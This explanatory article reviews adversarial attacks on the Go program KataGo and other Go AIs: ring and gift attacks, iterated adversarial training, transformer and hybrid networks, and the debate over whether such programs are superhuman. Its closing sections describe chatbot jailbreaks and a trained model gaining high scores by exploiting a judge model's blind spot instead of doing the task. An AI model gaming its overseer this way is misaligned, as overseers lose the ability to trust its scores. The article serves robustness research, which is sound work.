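In December 2022, KataGo began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the original adversary's attack. Go players later found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged, and adding these to the training raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. Even the initial share was substantial compared with Wu's estimate that dangerous large rings arise in fewer than 0.1 per cent of ordinary self-play games. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested how well this training protects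 KataGo against rings.

The retrained KataGo never lost to the original adversary. Researchers then trained new adversaries against it, each starting from an existing one. Wang's team trained the first of these in the table, and Tseng's team trained the other two. The second column gives the extra training each attack needed, in days on one graphics processor (GPU).

| KataGo network | Extra training for the attack | Adversary's wins, 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins, 65,536 visits |
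|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% | not reported |
| December 2023 | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 293 GPU-days | 75% | 56% |

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the attacks on the December network to the training data. The next adversary still beat the May 2024 network by building larger, more oblong rings. It started from an earlier adversary that had taken about 3,400 GPU-days to train, and its extra training took less than 1 per cent of the roughly 41,500 GPU-days used to train the May 2024 network.

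Each row pairs a different network with a different adversary, so the rising win rates do not prove that KataGo became easier to beat. Compared with the original adversary's 97 per cent win rate at 4,096 visits, the results suggest that the training helped, but not that it came close to removing the weakness.

Wu says in the interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". He blames the number of possible combinations. Capturing races differ in how many liberties each side has, how many they share, how large the eyes are, whether there is a ko and whether a third or fourth group is involved. If rings varied in only five ways, four with three possibilities each and one with two, there would already be 162 kinds of ring. A network that judged 95 per cent of them correctly would still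 misjudge about eight, any of which an adversary could exploit.

The training might need fewer examples if what the network learned from ordinary groups carried over to rings, but some useful rules of thumb fail there. If the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to an eye in the middle of the board, the eye is usually false, meaning that it won't keep the group alive. But in a shape called the two-headed dragon, where the group loops back on itself, two eyes that look false by this rule keep it alive. People also get this wrong at first, and Wu observes that they usually learn the idea quickly once somebody explains it, whereas the network has to see many variations.

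The same approach had a similar result on the 9-by-9 board. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes a network trained for several months on games from many different starting positions. According to Wu, these included many that KataGo had misjudged. The network became much stronger than the main networks on that board, but Wu says that its evaluations of many lines are still questionable.

### The gift attack

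Tseng's team also looked for attacks that did not use rings. They started one adversary from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had learned to build rings, and trained it against KataGo's December 2023 network. It won 91 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 visits. The team estimates that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

This adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones. Suppose KataGo has a stone on point A and adds another on the neighbouring point B, leaving both in atari. The adversary plays at C and captures them. KataGo could normally capture the stone on C by playing at A again, but that would leave one KataGo stone on A and nothing on B or C, exactly as before KataGo played at B. These games use positional superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position, so KataGo cannot recapture. One of the adversary's dead groups then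 comes back to life.

The exchange at B would not have helped KataGo even under a different ko rule. KataGo could have avoided the danger by connecting at C.

One of KataGo's input grids marks only the moves that superko forbids in the current position, and the recapture at A does not become an issue until two moves later. Wu examined positions like this and found that the network's predictions did not change with the superko rule. He suspects that the network has overgeneralised from similar shapes in ordinary games, where the moves come in a different order and the gift is harmless.

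Because the loss is only a few moves away, this adversary's win rate falls faster than those of the ring attacks as KataGo's visits increase. Training only on rings would not have prevented this attack.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Adding positions by hand requires somebody to find them first. Tseng's team tried to automate the process by alternately training KataGo and an adversary, starting with the June 2022 version of KataGo and the adversary that had beaten it. In each of nine rounds, they first trained KataGo, which played 18 per cent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.

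Each new version of KataGo, using 256 visits per move, soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against the adversary it had trained on. It also remained strong against earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games from all previous rounds. But it rarely won every game, even though the adversary played badly apart from its one trick. Every version also remained vulnerable when it used very little search.

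The ninth adversary beat the final KataGo in 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. Its total training took about a quarter as much computation as the final KataGo's. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight had done poorly, but the ninth could also beat all the earlier versions of KataGo. The team therefore thinks those three did poorly because they stopped improving too soon, rather than because KataGo was becoming secure.

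All nine attacks used rings, but they differed in the size and position of the ring, the surrounding stones and especially the group inside, which the last adversary kept very small. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, these differences are subtle to people and hardly affect how difficult the attack is to stop. A person can stop it by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring itself is captured. KataGo learned to stop each version of the attack, but what it learned did not carry over smoothly to the next.

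The training also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. With both sides using 4,096 visits, the final version lost 66 per cent of its games to the version it started from, a difference of about 115 Elo points.

To test whether the defence worked against adversaries outside its own training, the team attacked the final KataGo with a separate adversary. This adversary started from the same early version as the gift attack and had no access to the intermediate versions of KataGo. It still learned a ring attack, this time with a long ring and many stones left in atari, and won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits. Its training used less than 5 per cent of the computation that had gone into the final KataGo. After 500 GPU-days it was winning more than 60 per cent of games at 256 visits, and the original adversary had taken longer to reach that level against the unprotected KataGo.

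This attack largely failed, though, when KataGo searched more. At 4,096 visits the adversary won only 4 per cent of games, and further training did not help. Another new adversary, which started from the original ring attack, won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but also failed once KataGo searched much more. By contrast, once the original adversary could beat the unprotected KataGo at low visits, it soon learned to beat it at high visits as well.

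The nine rounds therefore seem to have made the remaining errors easier for search to correct, plausibly because KataGo now evaluated many ring positions properly. A search that began with a mistake would then often reach a position that the network evaluated correctly. But the ninth adversary still won 42 per cent of its games against KataGo at 65,536 visits, so some errors survived a large search.

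More rounds might help, but training the adversaries to find attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. The team suggests looking for ways to generate attacks with less computation, so that KataGo could train against a much wider range of them.

### Replacing convolution with a transformer

The programs known to be vulnerable to the ring attack probably all used convolutional networks. This fitted Wu's hypothesis that such a network learns to assess a group by passing information from stone to stone, a method that fails when the stones form a loop. Tseng's team tested the role of convolution by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network originally designed for images.

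A transformer exchanges information through a mechanism called attention. For each location i, the network calculates a weight a for every location j, depending on how relevant the information there appears to be. It then combines the information v from all of them:

new information at i = Σ a(i, j) · v(j)

The weights for each i add up to one. Information can cross the board in a single layer, but the network still has to learn which locations matter and how to use the information.

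The program, a 16-layer transformer, learned entirely from its own games. The team estimates that it played at the level of top professionals with 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professional players. A retrained version of the original adversary beat it in 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which plays ordinary Go at a novice's level, won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits without retraining. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, where the distances are short.

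The experiment shows that a network can have this weakness without convolution, but convolution may still contribute to KataGo's version of it, since two different networks can make the same mistake for different reasons. The transformer had also received only 563 GPU-days of training, less than 3 per cent of what KataGo's June 2022 network had. The adversary's extra training took about 409 GPU-days, nearly three quarters as much as the transformer's own training. Tseng's team leaves open the possibility that a much deeper transformer or some other design would not have the weakness.

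### A network that mixes both designs

ResTNet is a network that combines convolution and attention. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2024) compared arrangements of six blocks on 9-by-9 Go. The best had two convolutional blocks followed by one transformer block, then the same again. It won 60.8 per cent of games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 54.6 per cent for convolution alone and 39.9 per cent for transformer blocks alone. Putting a transformer block first gave poor results, which suggests that the network needs to recognise local shapes before it relates distant parts of the board.

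The experiments on the full-sized board used two ten-block networks, both trained on one million games between strong players on the Tygem server. One was entirely convolutional, while the other had three transformer blocks.

They then set up 24 positions from games in which the original adversary had beaten KataGo. Each position already contained a ring, and each network played the adversary 30 times from every position. The adversary won 70.4 per cent of its games against the convolutional network and 23.9 per cent against the mixed one.

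The networks also predicted who would own points on the board at the end of these games, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. Predicting 0, or "undecided", for every point would give an error of 1. The convolutional network's much higher error means that it often predicted the wrong owner with high confidence. The mixed network was much better, but its error was still slightly higher than that from predicting 0 everywhere.

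For ladders, Ju and colleagues collected about 1.7 million examples from the Tygem games, half of which ended in escape. They froze each network and trained a small additional output to predict from its internal numbers whether the stones would escape. On ladders set aside for testing, this output was right 59 per cent of the time with the convolutional network and 80 per cent with the mixed one. Predictions too close to the middle counted as wrong. Information about ladders was therefore easier to extract from the mixed network, but this does not show that the network used the information to choose its moves. Du tested for such use in Leela Zero by changing that program's internal numbers.

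Since both networks learned from the same games, the comparison is good evidence that design affects how well a network handles rings and ladders. It is weaker evidence of a repair, because both networks were small and neither went through self-play on the full board. The 720 games against each network came from only 24 openings, so a few positions that the network always lost could account for much of the 23.9 per cent.

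Most importantly, nobody trained an adversary against ResTNet. KataGo's seeded training had cut the original adversary's win rate to zero, a better result than ResTNet's, but new adversaries still beat KataGo. The ResTNet paper proposes testing the network against other adversarial strategies.

### Self-play as a suspected cause

After the transformer result, Tseng's team named self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself is unlikely to explore a plan that its opponent would never try. Spight had suspected that this "mutual blindness" was behind Leela Zero's trouble with ladders.

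One of the transformer's games against professionals gives this idea some support. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the professional Ryan Li steered the game into the "flying dagger", a very complicated corner opening that earlier programs were known to misplay. KataGo had trained on hand-made positions to correct this weakness, but the transformer had not, and it made several mistakes there, including a substantial one at move 34. Both the ring error and this opening weakness reappeared in a new design trained through self-play without special positions.

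However, self-play does not seem to be necessary for the ring error either. The convolutional network in the ResTNet experiment learned from human games, yet it often assigned points to the wrong player in the ring positions and lost most of its games from them. The network was fairly weak and would have lost some of those games anyway, but weakness does not easily explain why it was so confident in the wrong answer.

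All these networks were probably trained on too few rings. Large rings in danger are rare in self-play, and presumably in human games as well. If that is right, self-play causes the error mainly by failing to produce the positions that would correct it. The network's design then affects how well it evaluates positions unlike those in its training, which would explain why the mixed network did better than the convolutional one trained on the same games.

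A direct test would keep the network the same and change how it learns to play against opponents. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* suggests training a program against a varied population of strategies, or using methods that aim for a strategy no opponent can exploit. One such method has worked in the board game Stratego. The team also suggests letting a program keep learning while an adversary searches for its weaknesses. The team did not try any of these methods in Go.

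### KataGo's networks in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has continued to improve since those attacks. Its training page lists a larger 28-block design from May 2024 and two strong networks that the contributor hzy released in March and April 2026 with support from the company ZhiziGo. The first learned mostly from KataGo's public training data, using a new method for adjusting the weights. The second has 40 blocks, and KataGo began using it to generate self-play games. By July 2026, the project had collected more than 95 million training games, and a 40-block network from the same series had the highest reliable rating.

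Those ratings come from games between KataGo networks so, like AlphaGo's self-play ratings, they don't show whether a blind spot has gone.

By August 2026, KataGo had also released transformer networks. When Tseng's team had tried a transformer two years earlier, it was slower to train and weaker than a convolutional network given the same computation. The new ones are good enough that AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* announces a switch to the strongest of them, with the same number of visits and almost the same speed. The announcement claims "fewer misreads in complicated fights" but gives no figures for rings or ladders. The most recent network that Tseng's team attacked was from May 2024. Testing the new networks properly would require training another adversary against them, because KataGo's earlier networks had learned to beat the original adversary but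 still lost to new attacks.

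## The dispute over whether these programs are superhuman

The world's best professional needs a head start to compete with KataGo in an ordinary game. Yet Kellin Pelrine, an amateur who knows how to attack rings, has beaten it after giving it a nine-stone head start. People who disagree about whether such a program is superhuman mostly accept both facts but differ over whether "superhuman" means beating the best humans in ordinary play, withstanding a human who has prepared for the program, or never making an error that a human would avoid.

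### Beating the best players in ordinary games

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, AI Impacts' history of computer Go milestones, begins its entry on superhuman play with AlphaGo's win in May 2017. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017, both in formal matches without a handicap. By this standard, Go programs have been superhuman for about a decade.

A match in July 2026 gives some idea of the current gap between people and the top programs. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that he received a two-stone handicap and extra time because people can no longer compete with the top programs on even terms. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values the two stones at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per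 move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

Shin lost the first game heavily. He won the second by 4.5 points, so KataGo had made up roughly 12 points of his 17-point head start. He won the third by 11.5 points, and Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits a strategy of taking territory and avoiding fights. He won by protecting his head start, which is nearly the opposite of how Pelrine wins. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, but the results are consistent with the view that KataGo is well ahead in ordinary play. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports that Shin was the first human to defeat KataGo, which is true only if Pelrine's earlier wins don't count.

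### Withstanding an opponent who prepares

A stricter standard would require that no human can beat the program even after studying it. Taken literally, this would hold programs to a higher standard than human champions, who sometimes lose to opponents who have studied their games.

Game theory offers a more exact measure, exploitability, which Wang and colleagues describe as how much the best possible opponent gains over the result of perfect play. Suppose that a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and each side plays Black half the time. If both play perfectly and there are no draws, the same colour always wins, so each side averages 0.5. The original adversary won 97.3 per cent of its games against unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits. If it played both colours equally often, KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least about

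0.973 − 0.5 = 0.473

and the maximum is 0.5.

However, the best humans are also highly exploitable by this measure. In the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a reader asked whether KataGo was weakened when Pelrine beat it at 100,000 visits. Another commenter cited the research team's estimates that KataGo is already stronger than the top-ranked human with about 128 visits, and at least 500 Elo points stronger with 512. A 500-point lead means winning about 95 per cent of games, so the top human's exploitability is at least 0.45. The measure therefore hardly separates KataGo from a champion, even though a novice-level program can beat KataGo that consistently and only a much stronger player could do the same to a champion.

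*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* therefore also considers how much computation an attacker needs to train a successful adversary, and how efficiently a program can overcome its weaknesses by searching longer. Tseng's team also calls a program "human robust" if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not commit. AlphaGo's reply to Lee's wedge might be acceptable under this definition, since a professional watching the game also overlooked the better move.

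The definition does not specify which human sets the standard. The choice makes little difference for rings, because anyone can easily teach a novice to defend against the attack. KataGo therefore fails to meet the standard on rings, although it does so in ordinary play.

### Three players that one rating cannot rank

Wang and colleagues draw the relation between the adversary, KataGo and humans as a triangle. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary, as in rock, paper, scissors. If results were transitive, the adversary would also beat professionals, and amateurs would lose to it.

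An Elo rating cannot represent this, because it gives each player a single number. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of players A and B, then A's expected chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A novice on the research team beat the adversary as both Black and White. A rating calculated only from the adversary's win rate against KataGo would be about 620 points above KataGo's, and so at least 1,120 above the best human's. With that gap, the best human would be expected to beat it about once in 600 games.

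Wang and colleagues deliberately looked for non-transitivity, in this case an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. Such an adversary must be exploiting a specific weakness. A program that beat KataGo by playing better Go would only have confirmed that KataGo was imperfect, which was already certain because Go is too complex for perfect play.

The triangle also bears on a 2020 proposal by Czarnecki and co-authors that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases. Wang and colleagues take it to imply that results involving a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive. The proposal must be right at the limit of perfect play, because no opponent can gain anything against a perfect player. KataGo seems to be further from that limit than its results against humans suggested.

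### The case against the label

*There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* began as a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI. Its author had wrongly assumed that the adversary was a strong Go player and that no human could repeat its wins. The post originally described Go as "unsolved". Readers objected that a game is solved when its result under perfect play is known, which was never true of Go, so the author changed the title.

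The argument is that the programs are not better than every human, because a strong amateur can consistently beat the best of them. One commenter objected that people were only carrying out a strategy found by another program, which had used 7 to 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's own training. The author compared this to preparing for a game against the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. If a computer finds a flaw in one of Carlsen's openings and a player uses it to win, the player has beaten Carlsen, just as if the idea had come from a friend or a book.

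The commenter thought this was much less clear if the preparation meant questioning a simulation of Carlsen millions of times. The author replied that nobody could memorise all the winning lines such a search might produce. The player would have to learn a general idea and work out how to apply it in new positions, which is what chess skill consists of.

Pelrine's games support the author on this point. He got the idea from the adversary's training, but he still had to make it work on the board without help. The objection does narrow the claim, because his wins show what people can do after a machine has found the attack, and are little evidence of whether they would have found it themselves. Before the adversary existed, Wu had noticed that networks misjudge rings, but he had not turned this into a way of winning games.

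A commenter also objected that only KataGo had the weakness, but withdrew the objection after Tony Wang, one of the researchers, described the wins against other programs.

### Rare positions and years without an attack

The first argument for still calling these programs superhuman is that the weakness rarely matters. Wu estimates that dangerous large rings appear in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games. In top professional play, according to Wu, a notable case comes up only every few years, and Go commentators usually treat it as news.

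If KataGo lost one game in a thousand this way, its win rate against an opponent it normally beats 95 per cent of the time would fall to about 94.9 per cent. Few rating lists are precise enough to show that difference, which is less than 4 Elo points. Someone who uses KataGo to review their own games will almost never encounter the error.

The estimate assumes, however, that neither player is trying to make a ring. The rarity of rings in ordinary play is a good reason to trust KataGo in games between people who aren't looking for its weaknesses, but it is irrelevant against an opponent like Pelrine, who can make one in nearly every game.

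KataGo appeared in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals have used it as a sparring partner and to analyse games. Yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its weaknesses before they did, about three years later. This suggests that the attack was hard to discover, but not that it is hard to carry out, since other players copied it once they had seen it. Most KataGo users also had no reason to spend months looking for a way to beat it.

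The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Some Go players doubted that this was a real weakness, because it depended on computer scoring rules. Gleave and colleagues replied that nothing about how people play is built into KataGo, so it was largely luck that the trick failed under human rules. They also suggested that players might have found and fixed the problem long before if the trick had let them win. The ring attack makes that suggestion doubtful, because it works under ordinary playing conditions and still went unused.

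### Whether human experts have similar blind spots

Human experts have weaknesses too, and nobody has trained an adversary against one. The LessWrong post's author agreed that an adversary trained against Magnus Carlsen would find flaws and win consistently, but expected that only another top grandmaster could exploit them. The ring attack is different because the adversary that uses it is a very weak Go player.

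The author also imagined an exploit too simple to count. If two particular opening moves made Carlsen have a stroke and play at random, winning that way would not really be beating Carlsen. The ring attack is also a simple recipe, which could weaken the author's case, but Pelrine still has to surround a group, win a capturing race and hold enough of the board, all of which are part of Go. KataGo loses because it misjudges a position, which is a failure in the skill being disputed.

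The prediction about Carlsen has not been tested, and testing it would be very hard. The original adversary played about a million training games against copies of KataGo that did not learn from their losses. No person could play so many games, and a professional who lost a large ring of stones would watch for one in the next game. People who play against KataGo face a frozen program until its developers release a new network, so the comparison with a human who learns reflects actual play, though it may seem unfair to the program.

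By July 2024, some of the people closest to the work had qualified the label "superhuman". Adam Gleave, who led the research, said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that the team had started using the phrase "typically superhuman". In the same article, Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Both descriptions fit the evidence, as long as the average is taken over opponents who are not trying to exploit the program.

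### What the researchers infer for other AI systems

Wang and colleagues conclude that better average performance does not by itself make a system reliable in the worst case, so developers have to work on reliability separately. A single clear example is enough to establish this, and KataGo is one. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, and they take their success as a sign that many other systems are vulnerable, possibly including automated trading systems and self-driving vehicles.

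It is less certain that the Go results apply to other AI systems. The paper acknowledges that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and proposes testing strong AI systems in other games and settings. In parallel work, a DeepMind team trained an opponent that beat a replica of AlphaZero in 90 per cent of games without search and 65 per cent with 800 visits. Gleave and colleagues take the two results as strong evidence that the AlphaZero approach is "intrinsically vulnerable". If they are right, part of the problem may come from that approach, and the Go results are weaker evidence about systems trained differently.

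Tseng's team argues that Go should be an easier case than most because the programs are far better than people on average, an attacker can only make legal moves, and playing well does not conflict in principle with being hard to exploit. If developers cannot make a program reliable under these conditions, the team expects more open-ended tasks to be harder still. However, the two goals conflicted somewhat in practice, since nine rounds of training against adversaries made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The limit to legal moves is also less restrictive than it sounds, because an attacker who makes more than 100 moves can arrange the board in an enormous number of ways.

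In Scientific American, Gleave applied the argument to chatbots. He saw little prospect of researchers soon fixing jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to give harmful answers it has learned to refuse) if they cannot fix the problem in Go. Experiments on Go cannot show that the difficulty extends to chatbots. But Tseng's team notes that image classifiers and language models also fail badly on inputs designed to mislead them, so the case for separate work on reliability does not depend on Go alone.

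Gleave and colleagues are also concerned about AI systems that supervise other AI systems. Developers can train one model using scores from a second model that judges its behaviour. If the judge has a blind spot, the first model can get high scores by exploiting it instead of doing the task. Training could then find the blind spot as an adversary would, even if no person was looking for it.

Outside researchers drew different lessons. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, called the later study some of the strongest evidence so far that it is hard to make advanced models behave reliably as intended. Huan Zhang, of the University of Illinois, warned against concluding that people will keep important cognitive advantages over AI for some time. He thought the more important lesson was how little researchers understand the systems they build.

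Participants in the LessWrong discussion also debated the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners will learn the same basic concepts. The post's author counted KataGo as evidence against it, since liberties are fundamental to Go and the program seemed to have learned only an approximation of them. Another participant thought that KataGo had almost learned the right concept and might learn it fully if trained for reliability. Wu replied that the faulty counting method he suspects KataGo uses is also a simple concept and needs less memory than the correct one, so a program that rarely encounters large rings could learn either.

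One commenter welcomed the episode because researchers had used AI to find a weakness that developers could now remove. Later attacks on retrained versions of KataGo suggest this view was optimistic.
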